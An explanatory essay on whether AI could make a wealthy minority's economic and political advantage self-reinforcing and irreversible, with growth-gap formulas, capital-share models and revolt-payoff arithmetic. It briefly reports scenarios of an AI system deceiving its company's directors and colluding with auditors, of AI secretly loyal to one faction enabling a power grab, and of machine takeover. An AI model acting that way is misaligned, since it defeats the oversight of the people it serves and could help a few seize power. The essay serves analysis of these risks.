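# Wealth, Power and Advanced AI: Could an Entrenched Imbalance Be Reversed?

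## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) here means systems that could do much or all of the work people now do for pay. Such systems may change who owns the world's productive property and who makes political decisions. Some economists and AI researchers expect a small group of owners to keep growing richer relative to everyone else, and they think the resulting gap in power would be very hard to close. Others expect the gap to stay limited, or expect taxes, elections and competition to close it in time.

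The wealthy minority is the small group that owns most productive capital. The majority is everyone else, people who today live mainly on wages and public transfers. The claim has three steps.

The feedback step is that AI makes the wealthy minority's advantage self-reinforcing. Owners of machines earn income and use it to buy more machines, while the majority, whose main asset is its labour, has less and less to sell. The effort step is that the longer the majority waits, the more effort it takes to undo the advantage, where effort includes money, organising, legislation and personal risk. In the strong version, this effort grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period of time. The information step is that the wealthy minority can use its control of news outlets, online platforms or the AI systems people consult to stop the majority from seeing the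 problem or acting on it together.

The word "exponentially" matters here because exponential growth can look like steady growth for a generation and then far exceed it. Suppose reversal takes one unit of effort today. If the required effort rises by one unit a year, it reaches 21 units after twenty years and 41 after forty. If it doubles every five years, it reaches only 16 units after twenty years, but 256 after forty.

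Each step can be true while the others are false. Fortunes might compound for decades in a country where a parliament can pass a tax on them as easily in 2050 as today, since a vote takes the same effort whatever the size of the fortune. The effort of reversal might grow while the majority's resources grow just as fast, leaving the odds of reversal unchanged. Press owners might block every tax reform in a country whose wealth gap has not changed in fifty years. An imbalance would be irreversible if the effort needed to reverse it exceeded the effort available. The effort step is about the effort needed and the information step is mostly about the effort available, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

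### Capital, shares and bargaining

Capital is everything productive that people can own, including machines, software, data centres and shares in firms. In an ordinary taxi, the car is capital and the driver's work is labour. A self-driving taxi is capital that also does the driver's work.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. The rest, the labour share, goes to workers as wages. Imas and Trammell (2026), in *What remains scarce after AGI*, put the historical split at roughly 60% for wages and 30 to 40% for the owners of machines, land and claims on companies. They find it surprising that this split has lasted through the Industrial Revolution and all the automation since, and they ask whether it will survive better AI. The feedback step needs both a rising capital share and concentrated ownership, because if every household held an equal stake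 in the machines, the capital share could rise to 100% without making a minority richer than everyone else.

Economists often sum up inequality with the Gini coefficient, a number from 0 (everybody has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. With only two groups, and equal holdings inside each, the arithmetic reduces to

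G = s − p

where p is the wealthy minority's share of the population and s is its share of the wealth. If a tenth of the people own 70% of the wealth, G is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If they come to own 90%, G is 0.8.

Bargaining power is what a group can get because others need its work, taxes, votes or obedience, or fear its resistance. Train drivers have a lot of it when a city depends on them to run its trains, and much less once the trains are automated.

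An imbalance is entrenched when the people it favours can use their advantage to block the ordinary means of changing it. For example, an imbalance of wealth is entrenched if most voters favour a wealth tax (a tax on what people own rather than what they earn), but the few who would pay it spend enough on campaigns to defeat it at every election. Equally large fortunes in a country that collects such a tax every year are not entrenched in this sense.

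Halting an imbalance stops it from growing, while reversing it restores an earlier distribution of wealth or power. If the wealthy minority's share of all wealth has risen from 70% to 80%, a policy that holds it at 80% halts the imbalance. Returning to 70% would take much more. Either the government would have to move an eighth of the minority's wealth to the majority at once, or the majority's wealth would have to grow faster than the minority's for a long time, about 27 years if it grew two percentage points a year faster.

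### Wealth, income and power

Wealth is what a person owns at a given moment minus debts, and income is what they receive over a year. A newly qualified surgeon with large student loans has a high income and negative wealth, while a pensioner in a paid-off house in an expensive city may have a low income and high wealth. People can save income to build wealth, and wealth produces more income. The feedback step is a claim about how tightly AI would link the two. The growth gap, the yearly growth rate of the minority's wealth minus that of the majority's, measures the result.

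In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber: power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Money is one source of that ability. Others include votes, public offices, armed force and control of firms, and the people with the most money do not always hold these. For example, a general may command an army on a modest salary, and a founder with special voting shares may run a company while owning a small part of it.

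Wealth becomes political power only through channels such as campaign donations, lobbying, newspaper ownership and threats to move investment abroad. Laws can widen or narrow those channels, so a rising Gini coefficient does not show that the majority has lost power. A military coup could also take away the majority's power overnight without changing the Gini coefficient.

### Neither a coup nor a machine takeover

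People who worry about AI and power fear different outcomes. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes power grabs from economic forces and from interference with what people know. In one possible power grab, a military comes to rely on AI systems that someone has trained to obey one official or to be secretly loyal to a company's leaders. The official or the leaders could then seize the state without needing soldiers who might refuse. The claim about the wealthy minority involves the economic and informational routes. Property law may hold throughout, with owners legally buying machines, collecting what the machines earn, and spending some of it on politics.

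Each route can make the other easier. 80,000 Hours points out that concentrated wealth helps people gain political influence and prepare a power grab, and that a power grab helps them amass wealth. But someone could be confident that no coup will ever succeed in a mature democracy and still believe the claim about wealth.

In another family of scenarios, the machines themselves take control. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, trace this concern to how developers train AI systems. Training adjusts a system until it scores well on some objective, which does not guarantee that the system has learned the goal its developers meant. A system trained to further a company's business might learn to maximise quarterly revenue, and end up colluding with auditors and deceiving the company's directors. The claim about wealth assumes that the machines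 do obey, and the problem is whom they obey. Perfectly reliable AI would remove the danger of a machine takeover but could leave the gap between the wealthy minority and the majority untouched, or widen it, since reliable machines are worth more to their owners.

### Where the idea came from

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of the claim in *Machine intelligence and capital*. He began with a deliberately crude model in which whoever controls resources at one moment also controls whatever those resources go on to produce. He called the model empirically untenable, but he saw a good chance that AI would change this, and that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI might have very long-lasting consequences. He presented this as a guess about what is likely to happen and took no position on what should happen.

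Clarke and Whittlestone gave the clearest early statement of the feedback step. Firms with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers, and so acquire still more of all three. If AI's spread through society follows this pattern, they argued, cycles of inequality could become "even more difficult" to break than they are today. This is the weak version of the effort step, and they did not mention exponential growth.

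They drew two distinctions that have lasted. The first is between gaining control suddenly, by building far more powerful systems than anyone else, and gaining it gradually, as the labour share falls towards zero and people can no longer exchange work for income. The second is between obtaining power and retaining it, and AI might help a group do either or both. They also reported finding little literature on how AI might reduce inequality in a lasting way, beyond the possibility that faster growth would lift many people out of poverty. A companion paper, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), added that this wave of automation might move faster than earlier ones because an algorithm, unlike a steam engine, can be copied endlessly and distributed instantly.

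A year later the emphasis had moved from money to control. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warned of an "extreme, and perhaps irreversible concentration of power". They argue that persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons together might let a small group lock in its rule. Most of this concerns states, and they classify it as malicious use, but they also describe corporations that already lobby against restrictions and could use powerful AI to drown out citizens' voices. They supply much of the information step as well, arguing that the few actors able to build the most advanced systems could use them to spread their preferred account of events. They support these claims only with plausible mechanisms, illustrated by invented stories, so the "perhaps" before "irreversible" is warranted.

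The debate reached a wider public at the end of 2024 with L Rudolf L's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks. The essay disputes the common view that money would stop mattering once AGI exists. It argues that labour-replacing AI weakens society's incentives to care about people while making existing powers "more effective and entrenched". It is the essay people most often associate with the wealth gap, but L Rudolf L later added a note complaining that many readers had taken inequality between people to be his main concern, when he meant humanity's collective position and the prospects for social change.

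### How experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, panellists give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their ratings. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and power centralisation ranked close to the top.

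| Measure | Result for power centralisation |
|---|---|
| Mean severity, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.47 (the highest of any risk was 3.49) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8%) |
| The same, with pragmatic mitigations | 11% |
| Experts naming it among their three top concerns | 23.5% (only weapons and cyberattacks drew more, at 26.8%) |

Panellists rated an item that combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so the 18% is not the probability that a wealthy minority takes permanent control. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible civilisation-scale harm, such as authoritarian lock-in, and different experts may have had different meanings in mind. An imbalance that caused $100 billion in losses could still be reversible. Saeri and colleagues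 describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and the interval shows only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts.

The study does show that people who work on AI risks take this risk about as seriously as the risk from weapons, and that they doubt moderate policy would eliminate it. One panellist blamed "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". This remark combines the feedback step with a mild form of the effort step, but it covers only technical interventions and leaves open whether political ones could work.

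### What a complete argument has to show

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 8 October 2026) is a failure-mode analysis, which traces how an outcome could come about and which barriers would have to fail along the way. It sets a useful standard for judging claims about entrenched power. Concentration of power, it argues, does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so anyone who claims either must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

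The three-step claim is mainly about correction and less about harm. This matters because a majority far poorer than the minority might still be comfortable, free and able to vote. Stead and Hobbs include harm in their definition of extreme concentration, which requires that AI helps a small group acquire power, that the group uses that power to severely disempower most people, and that the arrangement then becomes impossible to contest or reverse in any meaningful way.

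The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* offers one possible explanation of why an imbalance might not be corrected. According to the post, the public is slow to notice what is happening and politics is slow to respond, while the wealthy minority gains influence over the response. Each delay makes the others worse, and existing proposals work too slowly to keep up with AI's displacement of workers. This is at least the right kind of explanation, since it gives a mechanism. But it depends on displacement outpacing the response, so it would fail if AI displaced workers slowly.

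Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence together with the lasting absence of any realistic way to regain it. Dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough. Their definition concerns humanity as a whole, and they concede that their notion of human agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A wealthy minority that keeps its influence is still part of humanity, so whether the majority's loss would qualify depends on a moral judgement about whose influence counts. Discussing collapsed civilisations, they add that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Similarly, a century of unreversed inequality would not prove that the inequality was irreversible. That would take separate evidence about taxes, votes and bargaining power.

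## Why some economists expect wealth to concentrate without limit

The most developed economic case for the feedback step is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They expect that under full automation, when machines can do all the work people do at lower cost, nearly all wealth will end up with whoever was wealthiest when the change came, or with their heirs. The prediction has no date, and it assumes that governments do not tax capital heavily and that wealthy people do not become far more generous.

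Wealth concentrates without limit if the ratio of the wealthy minority's wealth to the majority's grows without bound. The minority's share then approaches 100%, though the majority could still own more every year in absolute terms.

### Why the spiral did not happen before

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013). Piketty argued that, unless wars, heavy taxes or spendthrift heirs intervene, wealth tends to concentrate over generations because wealthy people save a larger share of their income than others and earn higher returns on their savings. For example, between 1980 and 2010, larger American university endowments earned higher returns, with the largest earning exceptionally high ones. He attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

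Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes unequal only if that asset earns a large share of all income. Two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects the national distribution of income. Piketty's argument therefore depended heavily on his view that capital's share of income rises as owners accumulate more capital.

Trammell and Patel side with the more usual view that capital and labour have been gross complements, meaning that each loses value when the other is scarce. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers. As owners accumulate capital, each new unit adds less to output, so returns fall, while workers become more valuable and wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own all the wells in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have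 far more water to sell, but the price falls so far that their combined income drops, and the benefit goes to the people who drink the water.

Several facts favour this reading of the past. Capital's share of income has long been stable, which is natural if capital and labour need each other but would be a coincidence if capital could do without workers. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that a shortage of labour limited production. If capital had been able to multiply on its own, each technical advance could have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace. Most statistical estimates also support this reading. Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output but its share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that, among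 other possible explanations, both countries regulated capital unusually heavily in those years.

The more accurately these economists explain the past, the more would change once labour stopped being scarce. Their explanation also makes their forecast hard to test against history, because every record they accept comes from an economy in which capital still required workers.

### What happens to the capital share

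The elasticity of substitution, written here as σ (sigma), measures how easily capital replaces labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker by about σ%. The standard production function in which this number stays constant is

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that competition pays each unit of capital or labour what the last unit adds to output. Multiplying those payments by the quantities of capital and labour, and dividing one total by the other, gives the capital share θ (theta):

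θ/(1−θ) = [a/(1−a)]·(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The sign of the exponent determines how the capital share changes as capital per worker grows. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the share falls. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and the share rises towards 100%. If σ is exactly 1, the first formula needs a different form and the share stays constant.

Take an economy with a capital share of 30% and let capital per worker rise tenfold, with technology otherwise unchanged.

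| After a tenfold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (30% at the start) | 8.5% | 30% | 57.5% |
| Output | ×1.50 | ×2.00 | ×2.72 |
| Total wages | ×1.96 | ×2.00 | ×1.65 |
| Total income of capital owners | ×0.42 | ×2.00 | ×5.21 |

When capital grows tenfold, the effect on its owners' income depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 0.6, their income from capital falls by more than half. If σ is 2, it rises more than fivefold, and another tenfold increase in capital would take their share of total income to 81%. Wages rise in both cases, so a collapse in labour's share of income does not by itself mean that workers get poorer.

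σ also affects the return on capital. As capital accumulates, the return falls towards zero if σ is 0.6, but never drops below 30% of its starting level if σ is 2. If that minimum return covers wear and tear, capital can keep producing more capital indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect AI to break the old correction in this way, because sufficiently capable robots and software would move σ from below 1 to above it.

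Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, had earlier worked through an extreme case, in which a machine worker is a perfect stand-in for a human one. Their production function is

Y = F(K, H + M)

where H is human labour, M is machine labour and K is the traditional capital that both work with. Because H and M simply add up, an employer does not care which it gets.

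Suppose 100 people work with 100 units of capital and produce an income of 100, of which 70 goes to wages and 30 to capital. Assume also that the elasticity of substitution between capital and total labour is 1. If ten machine workers are added, output rises to about 106.9. The owners of the machines receive 6.8, human wages fall to about 68, and the income of traditional capital rises to about 32. Human workers therefore lose roughly what the owners of traditional capital gain. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that this loss and gain are exactly equal for a small addition of machine labour.

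Over a longer period, investors respond by building more traditional capital. Once there are 110 units of it, the wage returns to its original level. If capital and total labour both grow a hundredfold, national income reaches 10,000, while the same 100 people still earn 70 between them. Their share of income falls from 70% to 0.7%, even though their wage is the same as at the start. This growth needs no further inventions, because existing machines can build more machines.

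This outcome does not hold if production needs land or other natural resources that nobody can make more of. The scarce resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the resource's owners collect the gains. Even where wages hold up, workers may be outbid for housing near a city centre. Korinek and Stiglitz think a tax on the scarce resource could compensate workers. They also describe how the replacement of labour could slow, since a shrinking labour share leaves less reward for inventing machines that replace workers, but they doubt this would always prevent full replacement.

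### Who owns the capital at the start

Wealth is already spread far more unevenly than income. In the United States, Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

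They expect worse than 0.75, because most people own the wrong kind of capital. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity. Most of a house's value usually comes from the building or from being near other people, rather than from the land itself. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Both the building and the proximity to other people should matter less in an automated economy. Homeowners would do better in the future Korinek and Stiglitz describe, where land is in high demand, at least if their homes are in desirable places. Trammell and Patel concede that land may eventually become much more valuable.

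The gains should go to shares in companies, whose ownership is highly concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%, which implies a Gini coefficient of about 0.9. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. Some economists therefore suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95.

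The distribution of wealth would settle there only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. Self-reinforcing concentration of wealth begins when saving rates or returns differ between people.

### How a growth gap turns into ownership of nearly everything

With no wages, a group's wealth grows each year by the part of its income it saves. Its growth rate is therefore its saving rate multiplied by its return. Say the wealthy minority saves 90% of a 10% return and the majority saves 50% of an 8% return:

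minority: 0.90 × 10% = 9% a year

majority: 0.50 × 8% = 4% a year

The growth gap, g, is 5 percentage points a year. If each group's wealth compounds continuously, the ratio of the minority's wealth to the majority's grows at the rate g. Writing s for the minority's share of all wealth and s₀ for its share at the start,

s/(1−s) = [s₀/(1−s₀)]·e^(g·t)

after t years, which rearranges to

s = s₀·e^(g·t) / (1 − s₀ + s₀·e^(g·t))

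If a minority begins with 30% of wealth, the ratio of its wealth to the majority's is 30 to 70, or 0.43. After 50 years g·t is 2.5, and e^2.5 is about 12.2, so the ratio is 5.2 and the minority holds 84% of all wealth. (Compounding once a year instead gives 82%.) The minority's share passes 50% after 17 years and 99% after 109. Over the first 50 years, the majority's wealth grows more than sevenfold while the minority's grows ninetyfold.

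If both groups instead save 70% of a 9% return, each group's wealth grows at 6.3% a year, g is zero, and the minority keeps its 30% share for ever. Equal saving rates and returns preserve the existing distribution without making it more equal. In the unequal example, saving matters more than returns. The gap in growth rates would be 4 percentage points if both groups earned 10% and only their saving differed, but 1.8 points if both saved 90% and only their returns differed.

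Wages used to limit such gaps. Suppose the majority also earned wages equal to a tenth of its wealth and saved half of those too. Its total income would be 18% of its wealth, so its wealth would grow by 9% a year and the gap would close. For the gap to stay closed, wages would also have to grow by 9% a year, and nothing guarantees that under full automation.

The formula gives the same end point for any gap that stays above zero, but reaching it takes much longer when the gap is small. With a gap of half a point, the minority would need 500 years to get from 30% to 84%. Higher returns shorten that time even if nobody changes their habits. If automation tripled both returns, to 30% and 24%, the gap would be 15 points and the same rise would take under 17 years. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so the speed of concentration depends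 as much on how fast the machine economy grows as on how much people differ.

### Why saving and returns might stay unequal

Wealthier people have saved more in the past, for reasons economists still dispute. Trammell and Patel's argument does not depend on those reasons. If nearly all income comes from investments and some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, those people will eventually be among the wealthiest.

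Trammell described who these people might be when Patel interviewed him and the economist Alex Imas in June 2026. Most people reach a point where more goods add little to their lives, and then they spend on other things, including other people's company and services. Somebody who wants to explore the universe may never reach that point, and so keeps investing. In the long run that person owns most of the wealth, and the economy's spending follows their tastes. Patel's present-day example was Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his Meta shares into dividends and spend them, but leaves the wealth in the company to pay for more data centres.

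Imas doubted that such people would be common. He said tycoons historically accumulated wealth to win admiration and then spent it, often on things like libraries. He also expected that if people tired of what capital can produce, returns would fall and wealthy investors would consume more. Trammell answered that a few exceptions are enough. He argued that some people have always wanted to accumulate without end, but they didn't take over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations gave it away.

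Returns differ between small and large investors partly because some investments come with fixed costs. If examining a private company costs $100,000 in lawyers' and analysts' fees, that equals 10% of a $1 million investment but only 0.01% of a $1 billion one. A good part of each year's growth also comes from small new firms that expand very quickly while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States was 8% in 2000 and later rose to 19%.

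They attribute most of that rise to intangible assets. Outsiders find it hard to value a firm whose worth lies in secret technology, and publishing the details can destroy that worth. Small investors cannot do their own research, so they will pay less for a share than a large fund that can. Firms might also lose interest in selling shares to the public if a handful of people owned nearly all the money. AI could counteract these effects by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. The essay leaves the outcome open but calls it unlikely that the return gap would vanish.

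By the time of his interview with Patel, Trammell sounded less worried about returns. He noted that private companies still made up well under 20% of the market value of American firms, excluding very small ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to go public soon. He guessed that buying a slice of the whole economy would keep getting easier, despite the recent move towards private ownership. He had also become more cautious about the capital share. His central prediction was still that new machine-made goods would keep absorbing people's spending, but he said it "could go either way". If small savers can buy the same assets as everyone else, the spiral has to depend on differences in saving alone.

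### What used to break up fortunes

The formula treats the wealthy minority as a fixed group, but its membership changes as new entrepreneurs overtake old investors. A founder who starts with little money can end up owning part of a firm that takes customers from the old investors' companies. This makes each generation unequal, but it stops the owners of the largest past fortunes from collecting all the gains. Under full automation, software would do the entrepreneur's work, and its owner could leave it to their children. Trammell and Patel think this source of turnover would then disappear.

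Ordinary saving would also do less to spread wealth. Young people today invest part of their wages for old age, which moves capital into new hands in every generation. People without wages could not start saving this way. A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, and less and less on knowledge, upbringing and talent. Longer lives could leave people waiting most of a lifetime for an inheritance.

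The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the wealthiest, because they had plenty of workers whom imported machines and methods could make more productive. If machines need no workers, those countries lose that advantage, and each country's income stays roughly in proportion to the capital it began with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them.

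That leaves spending as the main thing that could break up a fortune, and families already have ways to prevent it. A trust can pay descendants an income without letting them spend the principal. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make such restrictions easier to enforce, since people may be able to build agents that follow an instruction indefinitely. American law requires foundations to pay out 5% of their assets each year, but a fund earning 30% could do that and still grow by a quarter. A family that did spend its capital would have no wages to rebuild it with.

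The conclusion that wealth will concentrate without limit depends heavily on inheritance. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) assume that people are born with skills but no assets, build up wealth during their lives, and consume whatever is left when they die. Automation raises the demand for capital, and people will supply more of it only for a higher return. Those who live long enough for their wealth to compound at that higher return pull ahead of the rest. But inequality settles at a finite level because no one inherits that wealth, and each new person starts with no assets.

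In their model, incomes among people who earn the same wage follow a Pareto distribution, the pattern in which a few very large values account for much of the total. The thickness of its upper tail equals the capital share after depreciation. It follows that the top 1% of such a group receives a fraction 0.01^(1−θ) of its income, with θ now standing for that net share:

| Net capital share | Income share of the top 1% at a given wage |
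|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 90% | 63% |

As θ approaches 100%, so does the top share. The limit on inequality that Moll and colleagues found therefore no longer holds under the conditions Trammell and Patel describe, even without inheritance. The model was not designed for that extreme, in which newborns would own nothing and earn next to nothing, so the table is better read as a sign of direction than as a forecast.

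Owners' fortunes also diverge because of their different attitudes to risk. The Kelly rule, a formula from investment theory, gives the stake that maximises the long-run growth rate of a fortune. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, that stake is 20% of one's wealth each time. An investor who follows the rule typically grows their fortune by about 2% a round. Staking only 5% yields growth of about 0.9%, while staking half shrinks the fortune by about 3.4%, even though every bet is favourable. After a hundred rounds, an investor typically has 7.5 times the original fortune by staking 20%, 2.4 times by staking 5%, and only 3% of it by staking half.

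Trammell and Patel use a general version of this result. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and some people follow something close to the Kelly rule. The probability that those people own at least any given share of the world's wealth below 100%, even 99%, then approaches certainty over time. Equal saving rates and investment opportunities would therefore not be enough to keep wealth shares constant, because differences in caution also make wealth grow at different rates. The implied advice for anyone who starts outside the wealthy minority and wants to catch up is to take unusually large risks and expect to lose everything most of the time.

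### Racing for a share before the machines arrive

If wealth at the moment of transition matters so much, people who see it coming have a reason to save more beforehand. Maresca, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), builds a model of this race. In it, AI replaces all human labour at some uncertain date, and the AI workers are divided among households according to the wealth each holds on that day. A number λ (lambda) sets how strongly wealth counts. If one household has three times the wealth of another, the two split their AI workers like this:

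| λ | Richer household | Poorer household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics produce the division. The total number of workers stays fixed, so one household's gain is another's loss.

In this model, owning capital brings an ordinary return plus a better claim on future AI labour. Lending brings only interest, so lenders demand a higher rate to make up for the claim they forgo. With λ at 1, the interest rate on a one-year loan is 9.85% if households share the expectations of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and 16.34% if they share those of the forecasting platform Metaculus. Without the race, it is about 3% in both cases. Raising λ to 4 increases the rates only to 10.87% and 18.51%.

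Households begin by saving around 80% of output. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, since they expect to be much richer later. Because they all save equally hard, the extra saving leaves everyone's share unchanged and reduces everyone's consumption, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move leaves both worse off.

That cancelling-out occurs because Maresca assumes all households start with identical wealth and beliefs. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it means the model cannot show a gap opening between a minority and a majority. In an actual population, many people spend nearly all they earn on rent and food and could not save much more. Those who could would probably gain wealth relative to them, but the model does not establish this, and Maresca leaves unequal wealth to future work. He also calls the 80% saving rate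 extreme and expects that real households, many of which pay AI little attention, would respond less.

### The "capital singularity"

So far the growth gap has been a fixed number. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) suggest that it might widen as capital pools grow. They start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero and its producers struggle to earn anything. Societies have coped through patents, copyrights, secrecy and public funding for research. It has also helped that drawing useful conclusions from a mass of published material takes skill and time.

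AI removes much of that last difficulty. If a university publishes a design for a better battery today, a small firm with good engineers may spot its value first. If every company has an AI system that reads everything as it appears, they all spot it on the same day, and the profit goes to whoever can afford the factory. Economists have long disagreed about whether large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones. Vincent and colleagues expect that, with AI, they will.

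Investors would then have a reason to merge their capital and hand decisions to a few people or AI agents, and each merger would make the next one more attractive. On this view, the process has no natural limit. At the extreme, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", a handful of actors, or just one, would end up holding financial, informational and market power.

In the earlier example, a constant gap of 5 points took the minority from 30% of wealth to 84% in 50 years. If the gap started at 5 points and widened by one point each decade, the minority would reach 93% over the same period. No one knows how fast it would widen in practice. The paper is a position paper that neither includes a model nor estimates how steeply returns rise with size. It asserts that combining two market actors always makes them stronger than the sum of their parts. But large organisations can also be slow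 and wasteful, and the paper does not explain why AI would fix that.

Pooled capital can have many owners. A small committee may direct a pension fund that invests the savings of a million people. Trammell and Patel observe that where large investments earn more, it would be efficient for people to hand all their capital to a few managers in return for a proportional share of the profits. Each person's share of total wealth could then stay the same while very few people decided how to invest it.

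## Why the majority might lose the means to resist

Even if wealth concentrates as Trammell and Patel expect, everyone else will still vastly outnumber the wealthy. The majority could vote for a wealth tax, stop work or, as a last resort, revolt. The political argument for expecting entrenchment is that AI would weaken all of these responses while widening the wealth gap that provokes them.

### Why rulers gave up power before

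Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, drew on the history of Western Europe and Latin America to explain why wealthy rulers let poor people vote. In their theory, a wealthy minority governs, and the poor have no vote but can threaten unrest or revolution. The rulers can buy peace by handing over money. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the threat is often brief and is greatest in a crisis. Once it passes, nothing stops the rulers from taking the money back, so the poor have little reason to trust a promise of future payments. The vote gives them more security because it lets them set taxes in later years, when they can no longer threaten unrest.

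The majority can also lose the vote through a coup. Democracies redistribute more than the regimes they replace, which gives the wealthy a reason to back a coup, and many Latin American coups were intended specifically to reduce redistribution.

The rulers in this theory need not be rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) give the examples of white South Africans and, in some periods, Argentina's military. But the same people often end up with both wealth and power, because they can use either one to get the other.

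Carvalho (2025) extends this reasoning to AI in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Wealthy Europeans of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries feared riots and strikes because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Carvalho argues that if machines can run the factories and watch the crowds, the wealthy have less to fear from unrest and less reason to support democracy.

### When revolt pays

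The theory has a simple condition at its centre. Acemoglu (2019), in *Political Economy Lecture 8*, divides a society into a rich class and a larger poor one, which has no formal power but can still act together. Let r be the wealthy minority's share of all income, n the majority's share of the population and Y average income. Each member of the majority then receives

(1 − r)·Y / n

Now suppose a revolt always succeeds, destroys a share d of the country's output, and leaves the majority to divide the rest. Each member receives

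(1 − d)·Y / n

The majority therefore gains from a revolt when the minority's share of income, r, exceeds the share of output that the revolt destroys, d. For example, if 100 people have a total income of 1,000 and the richest ten receive 400, the other 90 get about 6.7 each. A revolt that destroys 30% of output would raise that to about 7.8, while one that destroys half would cut it to about 5.6.

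AI could push up both sides of this comparison. If it raises the minority's share of income, there is more to seize. But surveillance and automated weapons make revolt more costly and more likely to fail. To allow for failure, suppose a revolt succeeds with probability p and leaves the rebels with nothing if it fails. On average it then pays when

p·(1 − d) > 1 − r

With d at 30%, the chance of success that makes revolt worthwhile falls quickly as the minority's share rises:

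| Minority's share of income | Chance of success above which revolt pays |
|---|---|
| 40% | 86% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 95% | 7% |
| 99% | 1.4% |

Repression therefore has to become more effective as the minority's share grows. If that share rises from 80% to 99%, surveillance and force must make a revolt about twenty times less likely to succeed just to keep it from being worthwhile. In this model, an imbalance becomes entrenched only if control of the population improves faster than the potential gain from revolt grows.

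The same formula shows how much the minority would have to concede. Suppose the minority receives 80% of income and a revolt has a 50% chance of success. Revolt would bring the majority 35% of output on average, compared with the 20% it has now, so the minority must hand over at least 15% of output to prevent one. If surveillance cuts the chance of success to 20%, revolt would bring the majority only 14% on average, and the minority doesn't need to concede anything.

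Real people would be more cautious than the formula assumes. Even with 1% of all income, the majority might be much richer than today, and few comfortable people would risk everything for a small chance of a fortune. In that case, growth could deter resistance as effectively as a police force.

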